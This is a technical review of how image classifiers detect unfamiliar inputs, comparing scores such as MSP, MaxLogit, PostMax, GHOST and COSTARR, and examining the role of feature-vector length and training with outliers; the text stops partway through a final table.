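Van den Bergh and colleagues derive a length that guarantees high confidence. The probability of class c is above 1 − ε exactly when

z_c > log((1 − ε) / ε) + log Σ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. This log-sum-exp is at most the runner-up's logit plus log(K − 1). The network is therefore certain to give class c a probability above 1 − ε if its logit leads the runner-up's by more than

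log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(K − 1)

For 95% confidence, the first term is log 19 = 2.9. The second is 2.2 with 10 classes, which makes the required lead 5.1, and 6.9 with 1,000 classes, which makes it 9.9. These figures are for the worst case, in which all the rivals tie, so a smaller lead can be enough. If a single rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, a lead of about 2.9 gives 95% confidence however many classes there are.

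Without biases, the lead is the feature norm multiplied by the difference between the two largest values of aₖ. Dividing the required lead by this difference gives the required norm:

‖h‖ > [log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(K − 1)] / (a_c − largest other aⱼ)

In the three-class example, 95% confidence requires a lead of 3.64. Each unit of length adds 0.89 to the cat's lead over the dog, so a feature norm above 4.07 is enough. The vector (2, 1) has a norm of 2.24 and a cat probability of 0.84. Doubling it gives a norm of 4.47 and a probability of 0.98.

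Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that training pushes feature norms up. Weight decay limits the weight norms and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so a large logit requires a long feature vector. This explains why familiar inputs get long vectors, but not why unfamiliar inputs get shorter ones.

One of their own results shows the gap in the explanation. They also trained networks with an extra output class for outlier training images, which come from outside the known classes. Cross-entropy then rewards confident answers and long feature vectors on the outliers too. To their surprise, outliers still had shorter vectors than images from the known classes.

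### Feature norms during training

Vaze and colleagues tracked the feature norms during training. They trained VGG32, a small convolutional network, on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknown classes. One version had the usual 128 features, and the other had two, which let them plot every feature vector directly. Neither version had biases in its final layer.

At the start of training, test images from known and unknown classes had feature vectors of about the same length. During training, the lengths grew substantially more for known classes than for unknown ones, both with 2 features and with 128. The weight vectors of the final layer also grew, despite weight decay.

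The two-feature network can barely change the direction of its vectors, and Vaze and colleagues argue that it can lower the wrong logits of a hard example only by shrinking the vector. A network with 128 features and six classes can use many other directions, so the gap in vector length between known and unknown classes is more informative there. They infer that the network responds to images from new classes much as it responds to uncertain training images. The inference is plausible, but the curves compare known with unknown test images. Comparing easy with hard training images would test the argument more directly.

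On the 128-feature network, MaxLogit had a noticeably higher AUROC than MSP for separating known from unknown classes. The feature norm alone also performed very well, even though it contains no information about which class the network predicts.

Park and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, interpret the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network. A simple identity makes this less mysterious. For any vector h,

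‖h‖ = the largest value of u · h over all vectors u of length 1

The norm of a feature vector h is its largest dot product with any unit vector u, which occurs when u points in the direction of h. The norm is thus the MaxLogit of an imaginary classifier that has one class for every direction. It measures how strongly the input activates some combination of features, whether or not that combination matches a known class.

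The identity holds for every vector, including random ones, so it cannot by itself explain why familiar inputs have longer vectors. It does imply that, without biases, MaxLogit cannot exceed the feature norm times the largest weight norm. An input with a short feature vector must therefore have a low MaxLogit, while one with a long vector may have a high or low MaxLogit, depending on the vector's direction.

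### Better training or a better score?

Vaze and colleagues began this analysis to explain a correlation of 0.95, on the standard open-set benchmarks, between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Their explanation is that a stronger classifier pushes familiar inputs further from the origin but leaves ones it is uncertain about closer to it.

They then improved the training recipe, mainly by training longer and distorting the training images in more varied ways, and compared MSP and MaxLogit on the improved networks. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five ways of dividing the classes. The two CIFAR+ tests use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown.

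| Dataset | Known classes | MSP, as published earlier | MSP, improved training | MaxLogit, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 6 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

Vaze and colleagues report that their MaxLogit baseline beats the published MSP baseline by 15.6 points on average. Better training accounts for 13.9 of those points, and switching from MSP to MaxLogit accounts for the other 1.7. They trained their networks for 600 epochs, compared with 30 for the earlier networks.

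With equal training, MaxLogit still scores higher on all six datasets. Its lead ranges from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 on TinyImageNet, which has the most known classes of the six. This is further evidence that the number of classes does not determine how much MaxLogit helps. Unlike the other recipes, the one for TinyImageNet includes label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class below 1 and so removes the reward for ever longer feature vectors. Label smoothing can't fully explain the small lead, because MaxLogit led by only 0.7 points (69.6% against 68.9%) on TinyImageNet with a simpler recipe that did not use it.

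Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) extended the comparison to video in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*. They gave a network one example video of each of five actions and tested whether it could tell if a new video showed any of them. MaxLogit consistently beat MSP, which they attribute to the magnitude of the logits. They compared the two scores on one model, SAFSAR, and one dataset of people handling objects.

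The feature norm cannot explain that result because SAFSAR's logits are cosine similarities, which divide out the length of the feature vector. The common offset is a more likely explanation. It can vary here, as it does in CLIP, because the class vectors come from example videos. A new video can have low similarity to all five actions at once, which lowers MaxLogit but not necessarily MSP. The offset worked against MaxLogit with CLIP on textures, so its effect depends on the model and the data.

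### Missing familiar features

A feature vector could be short because many entries are slightly smaller or because a few are missing. Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a MaxLogit detector works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, rather than by detecting anything new about an unfamiliar object.

Suppose a network has learned feature detectors for wheels, handlebars and wings. A bicycle activates the first two, and their positive weights in the final layer produce a high bicycle logit. A sofa activates none of the three strongly, so every logit stays low and the sofa gets a low score, even without a detector for cushions.

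In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes had about 10 active features on average (features with a value above 1), while images from the other four classes had about 6. The pattern was the same at other thresholds, except for very small activations.

The second experiment checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC with the outline of each object marked, and trained a network on eight classes, including birds, boats and trains. Seven others, including cats, buses and sofas, served as novel classes. PASCAL supplied only 3,794 suitable images, so they added about 295,000 ImageNet photographs of matching objects. The test worked as follows:

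- They blurred the object in each photograph of a known class, left the background sharp, and compared the features before and after.
- A feature that became weaker was responding to the presence of the object. One that became stronger was responding to its absence.
- They divided each group by the sign of the feature's weight for the predicted class, which gave four types.
- For each photograph of a novel object, they measured how much each type lowered the logit compared with an average photograph of the predicted class.

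The novel photograph with the lowest MaxLogit gave these figures:

| Effect of the known object on the feature | Weight | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it | Positive | 6.23 |
| Weakens it | Negative | 1.11 |
| Strengthens it | Negative | 0.13 |
| Weakens it | Positive | 0.05 |

The first row contains the familiar features that should have been active but were not, which account for 83% of the reduction across the four types. The second row contains features that the known object normally suppresses, which also fits the hypothesis. Across all 857 novel photographs, features of the first type explained nearly all the variation in MaxLogit. In the novel photographs with the highest scores, these features were more active than in an average photograph of the predicted class.

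This is good evidence about how MaxLogit works, but weaker evidence about what the network detects. The researchers sorted the features by their response to known objects, so a feature that responded only to novel objects would have changed little in the blurring test and fallen outside all four types. Blurring also preserved the object's outline, so the test could miss features that depend on its shape. The feature vector may therefore contain signs of novelty that MaxLogit doesn't use.

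### New objects made of familiar parts

If the hypothesis is right, a new object made of familiar parts should activate many familiar features and wrongly get a high score. For example, a network trained on bicycles may accept a tricycle as familiar because it has wheels and handlebars. An image of a familiar object next to a novel one should also score high, because MaxLogit uses only the largest class logit. When something hides part of a familiar object, the score should be low enough for MaxLogit to flag the object as novel by mistake.

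*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where networks confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones. The Species results of Hendrycks and colleagues also fit the prediction. MaxLogit's AUROC was close to 50% on the unknown fish and mammals, which presumably shared eyes, fins or fur with known animals.

Vaze and colleagues tested similarity more systematically with their Semantic Shift Benchmark. For birds, they used labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, to measure how closely each unknown species resembled the known ones. The hard unknown species shared more attributes with a known species than the easy ones did. The team divided aircraft models in a similar way, and ImageNet classes by their distance in a tree of categories. They compared MaxLogit with ARPL+, which learns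 a point in feature space to represent "everything but" each class and scores inputs by their distance from these points.

| Dataset | MaxLogit AUROC (easy / hard) | ARPL+ AUROC (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 |

MaxLogit's AUROC falls by 9 points for birds and 8 for aircraft when the unknown classes are more similar to the known ones. The ImageNet row is less reliable because over 40% of the unknown data in such ImageNet divisions overlaps with the known classes, according to *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025).

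These results are consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. ARPL+'s performance drops about as much as MaxLogit's, and similar classes should be harder for any detector to separate. A stricter test would keep the parts of an object constant and change only their arrangement. If the MaxLogit score stayed high for a bicycle with its wheels mounted above the saddle, that would show that the method fails to detect novelty when all the familiar features are present.

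Dietterich and Guyer predicted that small, deliberate changes to an image could easily raise at least one logit and so hide a novel object. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed this on TinyImageNet in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. They could also make familiar images look novel, although lowering scores a lot was harder than raising them. When they raised the scores of all images, much of the ranking stayed the same because the scores of familiar images rose too. Changing only the novel images disrupted the ranking far more, but an attacker would need to know which images those were. The study covers one dataset and one type of network, but it shows that a high MaxLogit does not prove that an image contains a familiar object.

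### Information that the weights suppress

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that existing detectors rely on familiar features, but argue that the final layer discards useful evidence of novelty. When a feature's weight for a particular class is near zero, the feature has almost no effect on that class's logit, which they call attenuation. Attenuation helps the network tell known classes apart, but it also hides unexpected activity in those features.

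Suppose that a classifier has three features and two classes. The cat weights are (1.5, 1, 0) and the horse weights are (0, 0, 1), with no biases. Two inputs then give:

| Input | Features | Cat logit | Horse logit | Feature norm | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cat | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2.24 | 0.98 |
| Unknown animal | (2, 1, 3) | 4 | 3 | 3.74 | 0.73 |

The unknown animal has all the features of a cat and a strong third feature that a cat lacks. MaxLogit is 4 for both inputs because the third feature has no weight in the cat logit. MSP falls because that feature raises the horse logit. If the feature had little weight in every known class, MSP would not detect it either. The unknown animal also has the *longer* feature vector, since unexpected features add to the length just as familiar ones do.

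Rabinowitz and colleagues' proposed repair, a score called COSTARR, uses the features both before and after the weights have acted on them:

- It multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class, but keeps the products as a list and does not add them up.
- It joins this list to the original feature vector.
- It takes the cosine between the joined list and the average joined list for correctly classified training images of that class, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
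- It multiplies this similarity by the largest logit, which it has also rescaled to between 0 and 1.

If the familiar cat in the example is typical of its class, its similarity is 1. The unknown animal's similarity is 0.90, so it scores lower than the cat even though both have the same logit. The cosine ignores the overall length of the joined list, so the feature norm affects COSTARR only through the logit.

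For one ImageNet class, for example, the average logit was 8.96 for 40 familiar images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to the class. The average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

The table compares several scores on networks trained on the ImageNet classes, with NINCO images as the unknown inputs. The measure is the area under the open-set classification rate curve, in percent. This curve plots the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs it accepts. PostMax is an earlier method that divides the largest logit by the feature norm.

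| Network | MaxLogit | MSP | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 67.7 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 73.5 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| ViT-H | 70.9 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 80.3 |
| Hiera-H | 70.6 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 81.2 |

COSTARR performs best on all five networks. MSP beats MaxLogit on each of them, and also with the three other sets of unknown images that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested. Part of MSP's advantage may come from the measure, which favours scores that are low for misclassified images of known classes.

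The evidence for the attenuation hypothesis is less clear. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that a detector needs both the original and the weighted features. On the ResNet-50, a version that compared only the original features with the class averages reached 68.1% on NINCO, and adding the weighted features raised this to 69.0%. On Hiera-H, both versions reached 80.9%. Most of the improvement over MaxLogit therefore seems to come from comparing the whole feature vector with the class average. These versions also choose the class by similarity instead of by the largest logit, so some of the differences may reflect accuracy on known classes.

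Other repairs also use evidence beyond the absence of familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds a separate score for novel features to the usual familiarity score. Berti and colleagues subtract the features of the closest known action from those of the new video, which preserves anything unexpected, and train a small network to evaluate the difference. On the dataset where they compared MaxLogit with MSP, this raised AUROC from 70.4% to 72.2% with one example video per action, and from 77.1% to 81.6% with five. Unlike COSTARR, their method requires training on videos that the network should reject.

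The designers of PostMax observed that unfamiliar inputs had longer feature vectors than familiar ones on large-scale data, the opposite of what Vaze and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. PostMax divides the largest logit by the vector's norm, which should make detection worse if familiar inputs have longer vectors, but it beats MaxLogit on four of the five networks.

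## Can the length of the feature vector be trusted?

A large logit can come from a long feature vector or from one that points closely along a class's weights. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated the two to find out which one makes MaxLogit work. They leave out biases and assume that all classes end up with weight vectors of about the same length. Up to a constant factor, MaxLogit is then the product of two scores:

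- **MaxCosine** is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector, so it depends only on direction.
- **MaxNorm** is the feature norm ‖h‖, so it depends only on length.

For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and tested on six collections of unfamiliar pictures, the average AUROC was 81.8% for MaxCosine, 56.9% for MaxNorm and 81.0% for MaxLogit. Length alone (MaxNorm) did only a little better than chance, and multiplying direction by length (MaxLogit) did slightly worse than using direction alone (MaxCosine).

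Suppose a familiar picture has a feature norm of 10 and a MaxCosine of 0.8, while an unfamiliar one has a norm of 18 and a MaxCosine of 0.5. If the weight vectors have length 1, the largest logits are 8 and 9, so the unfamiliar picture looks more familiar by its max-logit score.

Zhang and Xiang's remedy, Decoupling MaxLogit (DML), adds the two scores and lets direction count for more:

DML = λ · MaxCosine + MaxNorm

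Zhang and Xiang first divide each score by its total over familiar data to put both on a comparable scale. If we simplify by dividing by the familiar picture's own values, λ = 1 gives 2.0 for the familiar picture and 2.4 for the unfamiliar one. With λ = 3 the scores are 4.0 and 3.7, so the familiar picture ranks higher, as it should. They choose λ by testing on Gaussian noise.

On CIFAR-100, DML reached an AUROC of 82.3%, only 0.6 points above MaxCosine alone. Its FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted) was 74.0%, slightly worse than MaxLogit's 73.1%. On cropped LSUN scenes, its AUROC was 87.6%, well below MaxLogit's 92.9%, so reducing the weight of length can also hurt. DML did better on ImageNet, lowering FPR95 from 61.2% to 54.7%.

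### Training can make length useful

Zhang and Xiang then changed how they trained the network, in three ways:

- A *cosine classifier* computes each logit as 40 times the cosine, so the network can no longer reduce its loss by making a feature vector longer.
- *Center loss* adds a penalty for the squared distance between a feature vector and the average for its class, which makes each class more compact.
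- *Focal loss* multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. A picture with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on hard pictures.

The table gives AUROC in percent on CIFAR-100. The last column measures how much feature vectors vary within a class relative to the differences between classes.

| Final layer and loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MaxLogit | DML | Spread within classes |
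|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 81.8 | 56.9 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 3778 |
| Linear, focal | 81.5 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 4115 |
| Linear, center | 79.0 | 64.9 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 2106 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 84.1 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 396 |
| Cosine, focal | 90.9 | 69.9 | 83.4 | 89.4 | 554 |
| Cosine, center | 77.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 251 |

With a cosine classifier and center loss, length separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures far better than direction does. Zhang and Xiang's main conclusion, that length worsens MaxLogit's performance, therefore applies only to some ways of training. With a linear layer and focal loss, the AUROC of MaxNorm is below 50%, so unfamiliar pictures tended to have longer vectors than familiar ones.

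MaxNorm improves steadily across all six rows as the spread within classes falls. Zhang and Xiang's explanation is that a network with a linear final layer can reduce its loss by lengthening the vectors of easy pictures while neglecting hard ones. Familiar pictures then vary widely in length, and the short ones overlap with unfamiliar pictures.

Vaze and colleagues found that the feature norm alone detected unknown classes very well. Their network differed from Zhang and Xiang's in architecture and training recipe, and it had six known classes instead of 100. Their unknowns were held-out CIFAR-10 classes rather than images from other datasets. Training clearly can matter, since MaxNorm's AUROC in the table ranges from 44% to 90% with the same data and architecture. But the cosine classifier and center loss can't explain why length worked for Vaze and colleagues, who used neither. The small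 number of classes is a plausible reason, though neither paper tests its effect separately.

A final version, DML+, takes MaxCosine from a network trained with focal loss and MaxNorm from a second one trained with center loss, both with cosine classifiers. It reached 91.6% on CIFAR-100 and 93.2% on ImageNet. Both results were less than a point above the better of its two parts, and DML+ required twice the training. The two parts fail on different pictures, however. On ImageNet, MaxNorm had an AUROC of 97.9% for photographs of plants and animals but 85.2% for textures, while MaxCosine had 93.8% and 94.4%.

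### PostMax and longer unknown vectors

In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024) report that unknown inputs generally have longer feature vectors than familiar ones in modern networks trained on ImageNet. As an illustration, they compared 20 images of one ImageNet class with 100 images that a large Vision Transformer had mistaken for that class, 20 from each of five unknown collections. The average feature norm was 3.48 for the familiar images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the unknown ones.

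The largest logit divided by the feature norm averaged 2.64 for the familiar images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the unknown ones. Multiplying these ratios by the average feature norms gives a largest logit of roughly 9 for the familiar images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones. Dividing by the norm therefore separates the two groups, which the raw logits would barely do.

PostMax uses this division. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a threshold, to the divided logits of correctly classified training images. A new image's score is the fitted distribution's cumulative probability at that image's divided logit. *SmoothOperator* (2026) gives the same reason for the division.

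The fitted distribution turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 but never reverses the order of two images. The division determines the ranking:

z_max / ‖h‖ = ‖w‖ · cos α + b / ‖h‖

If the weight vectors have equal lengths and the biases are negligible, the maximum logit divided by the feature norm is MaxCosine multiplied by a constant. PostMax and MaxCosine should then rank inputs almost identically. The PostMax team started from the observation that unknown inputs have longer vectors, whereas Zhang and Xiang's training curves for CIFAR-100 show shorter vectors for unfamiliar pictures, on average. Dividing by the norm can help in either case, as long as length adds more noise than useful information, so the success of PostMax is not evidence that unknown inputs have longer vectors.

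On Hiera-H, a large transformer, PostMax had AUROCs of 86% to 96% across seven unknown collections, compared with 72% to 88% for MaxLogit and 79% to 92% for MSP. It also led on ConvNeXtV2-H, a convolutional network.

Cruz and colleagues also measured operational open-set accuracy, which takes the choice of threshold into account. They set the threshold in advance, using validation images and a stand-in collection of unknowns, and then measured how well the system labeled known test images and rejected unknown ones. With the two tasks weighted equally, PostMax averaged 79% on Hiera-H, MSP 76% and MaxLogit 71%.

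The result depends on the stand-in unknowns used to set the threshold. When Cruz and colleagues set it with easy unknowns and tested on hard ones, PostMax scored 63% and MSP 67%. PostMax ranked the inputs better, with an AUROC of 77% against 73%, but its threshold transferred less well to the hard unknowns.

#### Why might the lengths reverse?

Cruz and colleagues hypothesize that the number of classes affects whether unknown images have shorter or longer feature vectors than known ones. With few classes, random features are unlikely to combine into a strong response, but with many, an unknown image may weakly activate many features, which together make a long vector. They advise multiplying by the norm instead of dividing by it if a preliminary test shows that unknowns have shorter vectors.

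The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Xiang's ResNet-50 had all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and with a cosine classifier and center loss, MaxNorm alone reached an average AUROC of 92.4%, so familiar pictures must have had longer vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks, and PostMax beat MaxLogit on all but the ResNet-50. All five had learned the same classes, so something else about the newer networks must make dividing by vector length more useful.

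Architecture is one possible explanation. ConvNeXt and many transformers apply layer normalization before the final layer, which puts feature vectors on a standard scale and then adjusts each feature with learned weights. The length of the vector is therefore determined differently than in a ResNet. These networks also use different training recipes from ResNets. A fair test would train a ResNet and a ConvNeXt with the same recipe and vary only the number of classes.

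### GHOST: what is normal for each class

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, propose a score that works without knowing whether unknown inputs have longer or shorter vectors. GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, checks every feature against what is normal for the predicted class:

- For each class, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature over the correctly classified training images.
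- For a new image, add up how many standard deviations each feature is from the mean of the predicted class: s = Σ |h_d − μ_d| / σ_d, where d runs over the features.
- Divide the largest logit by s.

Take cat weights of (1.5, 1, 0) with no bias, and suppose that cats have feature means of (2.2, 0.8, 0.1) and standard deviations of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The table compares GHOST with the division that PostMax uses:

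| Input | Features | Largest logit | Logit / norm | Deviation s | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cat | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 1.79 | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| Extra feature | (2, 1, 3) | 4 | 1.07 | 15.5 | 0.26 |
| Half the length | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 1.79 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| Twice the length | (4, 2, 0) | 8 | 1.79 | 8 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the norm detects the input that has an extra feature but scores the short and long vectors as perfectly normal. GHOST gives all three unusual inputs lower scores than the familiar cat. MaxLogit would rate the long vector as the most familiar of the four.

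GHOST also limits the effect of a linear layer's logits growing without bound far from the training data. As a vector moves further along the cat weights, the logit and the deviation grow in proportion, so the GHOST score levels off at 0.52. A threshold below 0.52 would still accept such inputs.

GHOST treats each feature separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of individually normal values. But it has no settings to tune, and because each class has its own averages, classes with naturally variable features aren't judged by the same standard as uniform ones. On a large transformer with OpenImage-O pictures as unknowns, GHOST beat MSP overall and on the easiest and hardest tenths of the known classes.

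Van den Bergh and colleagues compared these scores on several datasets, including the three divisions of the ImageNet classes that Bisgin and colleagues used (the protocols P1, P2 and P3). P1 is the one whose known classes are all dogs. P2 divides the hunting dogs between known classes and outlier training examples, and P3 divides several broader groups among known, outlier and unknown classes. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained with cross-entropy on known classes only:

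| Dataset | MSP | MaxLogit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.6 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet P1 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet P2 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet P3 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

MaxLogit beats PostMax by about two points on the two CIFAR tests, so the vector length that PostMax divides out was useful there. On P2 and P3, PostMax leads by a point or less. Dividing by length helped on those tests even though unknown images had shorter vectors than known ones in these ImageNet networks, the opposite of the pattern that motivated the division.

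GHOST has a serious weakness on CIFAR+50 that is not visible in its AUROC. At a threshold that accepts 1% of unknown images, GHOST accepted and correctly labelled only 12% of the known ones, compared with 61% for MaxLogit. A few unknown images must have received some of the highest GHOST scores. On P1, GHOST did better than MaxLogit, with 71% compared with 64%.

### CLIP: no length to lose

Zhang and Xiang argue that MSP and MaxLogit differ mainly because softmax removes information about the feature norm. CLIP offers a simple test because it rescales its picture and caption vectors to length 1, so every feature norm is the same and MaxLogit is MaxCosine multiplied by a constant. If they are right, MSP and MaxLogit should perform about equally on CLIP.

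Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) for such models in 2022. MCM divides the similarities between a picture and each class description by a temperature τ, then computes MSP from the results. According to Liang and colleagues, MCM generally separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than MaxLogit does.

Suppose that two pictures have these similarities to three class descriptions:

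| Picture | Similarities | MaxCosine | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.357 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.31, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.339 | 0.84 |

The unfamiliar picture is moderately similar to every class, so its largest similarity is slightly higher than the familiar picture's. Softmax cancels this shared level and depends only on the gaps between similarities, so the familiar picture scores higher at both temperatures. At a low temperature, only the classes with similarities close to the largest have much effect, while at a high temperature every class counts almost equally.

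Liang and colleagues' results for CLIP on ImageNet fit this example. When the unfamiliar pictures were quite unlike ImageNet, MCM's false acceptance rate was 21 percentage points lower than MaxLogit's. The feature norm is the same for every picture, so it cannot explain this difference. The common offset is the more likely cause.

### Making unknown inputs short on purpose

One can train a network to give unknown inputs short feature vectors, rather than rely on it to do so untrained, by using images from outside the known classes. *Outlier exposure* does this indirectly. Its loss on an outlier training example is the average of −log pₖ over the K known classes, which is smallest when every class has the same probability. Without biases, a feature vector of zero makes all the logits equal, so shortening the vector is an easy way to lower this loss.

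The *Objectosphere loss*, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018, controls the length directly. In the form that van den Bergh and colleagues use, it adds one of two penalties to a loss of the same kind:

- for an image from a known class, λ · max(0, ξ − ‖h‖²)
- for an outlier training example, λ · ‖h‖²

The first penalty pushes the feature vectors of known images to a minimum length, and the second pulls those of outliers towards zero. With ξ = 10, a known image with feature vector h = (2, 1) has a squared length of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The penalty disappears once the vector's length reaches √10, or about 3.2. An outlier with the same feature vector would also have a penalty of 5λ, but its penalty would disappear only if the vector shrank to zero.

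The simplest alternative is to give the outliers their own output class and train with ordinary cross-entropy. Van den Bergh and colleagues do this, then score each image using only the outputs for the known classes.

### Magnitude collapse

Van den Bergh and colleagues tested whether these training methods work well with the scores people pair them with. They crossed five training methods with five scores (MSP, OpenMax, MaxLogit, PostMax and GHOST). Two of the training methods, cross-entropy and ARPL, use only known classes, while outlier exposure, Objectosphere and the extra class also use outliers. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each ImageNet protocol and used a smaller network for CIFAR.

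On CIFAR+50, training on outliers was a clear success. Under MSP, it raised the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which rewards both correct labels and rejected unknowns, from 90.4% to between 96.2% and 96.3%. The choice of score mattered much less. The results were very different on P3, the protocol that van den Bergh and colleagues consider hardest:

| Training | MSP | OpenMax | MaxLogit | PostMax | GHOST |
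|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| ARPL | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Extra class | 77.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Objectosphere | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

PostMax works best with the extra class and worst with Objectosphere. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere no longer beat ordinary training under any score, apart from a tie and a lead of 0.1 points for Objectosphere. The differences are small, and the ImageNet results have no error bars, so gaps of less than a point may be noise.

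The two training methods that use only known classes gained about the same amount from a better score. On P1, for example, switching from MSP to GHOST added 1.5 points with either method.

Van den Bergh and colleagues blame the poor results on what they call magnitude collapse. When a known class resembles some of the outliers, shortening the outliers' feature vectors also shortens those of the known class. Its images then overlap with outliers, unknowns and other known classes near the origin. PostMax is especially vulnerable because it divides the logit by the feature vector's norm. After outlier exposure or Objectosphere, some norms were below 1, so dividing by them raised the logit. Van den Bergh and colleagues added 1 to the norm to prevent this and also tried multiplying by the norm, but neither change removed the problem.

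#### A digit and a letter that look alike

Suppose a digit classifier has ten known classes and is trained with letters as outliers. If a handwritten "1" and a lowercase "l" look identical and are equally common in training, any network must give them the same feature vector. Each training method handles this conflict differently.

With the loss that Objectosphere builds on, the digit's target is a probability of 1 for class "1", and the letter's target is 0.1 for every digit. The best compromise is the average, 0.55 for class "1" and 0.05 for each of the others. This requires the top logit to exceed the rest by only log(0.55 / 0.05) = 2.4, whereas a probability of 99% would require a lead of 6.8. If the direction stays the same, the vector needs to be only about a third as long. Objectosphere's own penalties can't resolve the conflict. While the squared length is below ξ, the two penalties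 add up to λξ regardless of the length, so their gradients cancel. Above ξ, only the letter's penalty remains, and it reduces the length.

With an extra class, the best compromise is to assign a probability of 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to the extra class. The two logits are then equal, but both can be far above the other nine, so the feature vector can stay long. MaxLogit for the known classes can therefore stay high even though MSP is only 0.5.

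This would also help explain why the extra class needs the right score. On P3, the network with the extra class had an operational accuracy of 70.7% with MSP and 79.4% with PostMax, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary network with MSP. Objectosphere's accuracy fell from 75.2% with MSP to 71.4% with PostMax.

#### Evidence for the collapse

If short vectors cause the damage, classes with shorter vectors should be recognised less often. Van den Bergh and colleagues tested this by plotting each known class's average feature norm against the share of its images that the system accepted and labelled correctly. For outlier exposure and Objectosphere on P3, a linear fit explained up to 38% of the variation between classes (R²). On P1, where they consider the outliers less similar to the known classes, it often explained less than 10%.

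The relationship on P3 is substantial, but most of the variation must have other causes. R² reached 80% on CIFAR, but this is weak evidence because there were only four known classes. Difficult classes might also have short vectors for reasons unrelated to the outliers. The extra class is a useful control because it used the same outliers without the same loss of performance.

Some of the damage from outlier exposure is to classification. On P3 with MSP, accuracy on the known classes fell from 85.7% to 84.6%, even though unknown images became easier to detect, with AUROC rising from 86.4% to 87.5%. Reporting only AUROC would make this look like an improvement.

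Van den Bergh and colleagues also reproduced the conflict between digits and letters. They used handwritten digits as known classes, the letters a to m as outliers and n to z as unknowns. The digit 1 resembles "i" and "l", and 9 resembles "g" and "q". With outlier exposure and Objectosphere, the feature vectors of both digits moved towards the origin. The table gives the percentage of images that each system accepted and labelled correctly, from the worst of the five scores to the best:

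| Images | Cross-entropy | ARPL | Extra class | Outlier exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
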